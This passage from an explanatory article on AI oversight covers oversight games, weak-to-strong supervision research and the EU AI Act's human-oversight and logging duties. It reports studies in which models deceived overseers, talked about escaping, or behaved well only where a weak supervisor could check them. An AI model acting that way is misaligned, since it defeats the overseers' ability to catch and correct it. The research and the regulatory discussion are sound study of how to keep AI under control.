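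Oversight also has to keep working. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which the test is repeated and any failure is permanent. With a 99 per cent chance of success in each round, far better than any of their estimates, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models deceived only because their instructions told them to, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and talking about escaping in a story is different from doing it. The models were those available in early 2025. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any present system, but the method could give useful figures if somebody applied it to current models and realistic tasks. It also gives a standard for a good oversight scheme, which should favour the overseer when both sides are equally able and favour it more as both improve.

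### Training a stronger system with a weaker one

Another approach is to use a weak supervisor to train a strong system, so that there is less to catch afterwards. In Ashby's bound, this lowers the variety of disturbances by changing what the system tends to do, without changing what it is able to do. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which were often wrong.

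GPT-4 did better than its teacher. On language tasks, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers where they differed from the teacher's labels. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, and the labels only had to show which task was wanted. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what overseers need.

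In 2024 Wenkai Yang and colleagues trained strong models under weak supervision while giving them a conflicting goal. Some of the strong models behaved well on questions the weak supervisor could judge and badly on questions it couldn't. The problem grew as the gap in ability widened, and putting a model of intermediate ability between the two reduced it somewhat. The researchers could detect the problem because they had the right answers, which an overseer of a system more capable than any person might not have.

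### The legal duty to provide human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their outputs and stop them. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

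Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *The National Law Review*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Article 12 of the Act separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Janssen argues that a plain log might satisfy this requirement but still be useless as evidence that anyone could have intervened, if it doesn't show who had the authority and time to do so.

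Whether an overseer has enough time depends partly on how many decisions there are to review. Suppose an AI system that screens job applicants makes 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and a recruiter can override any of them. The recruiter has all the responses needed, accept and reject, but only about 58 seconds to choose between them for each recommendation.
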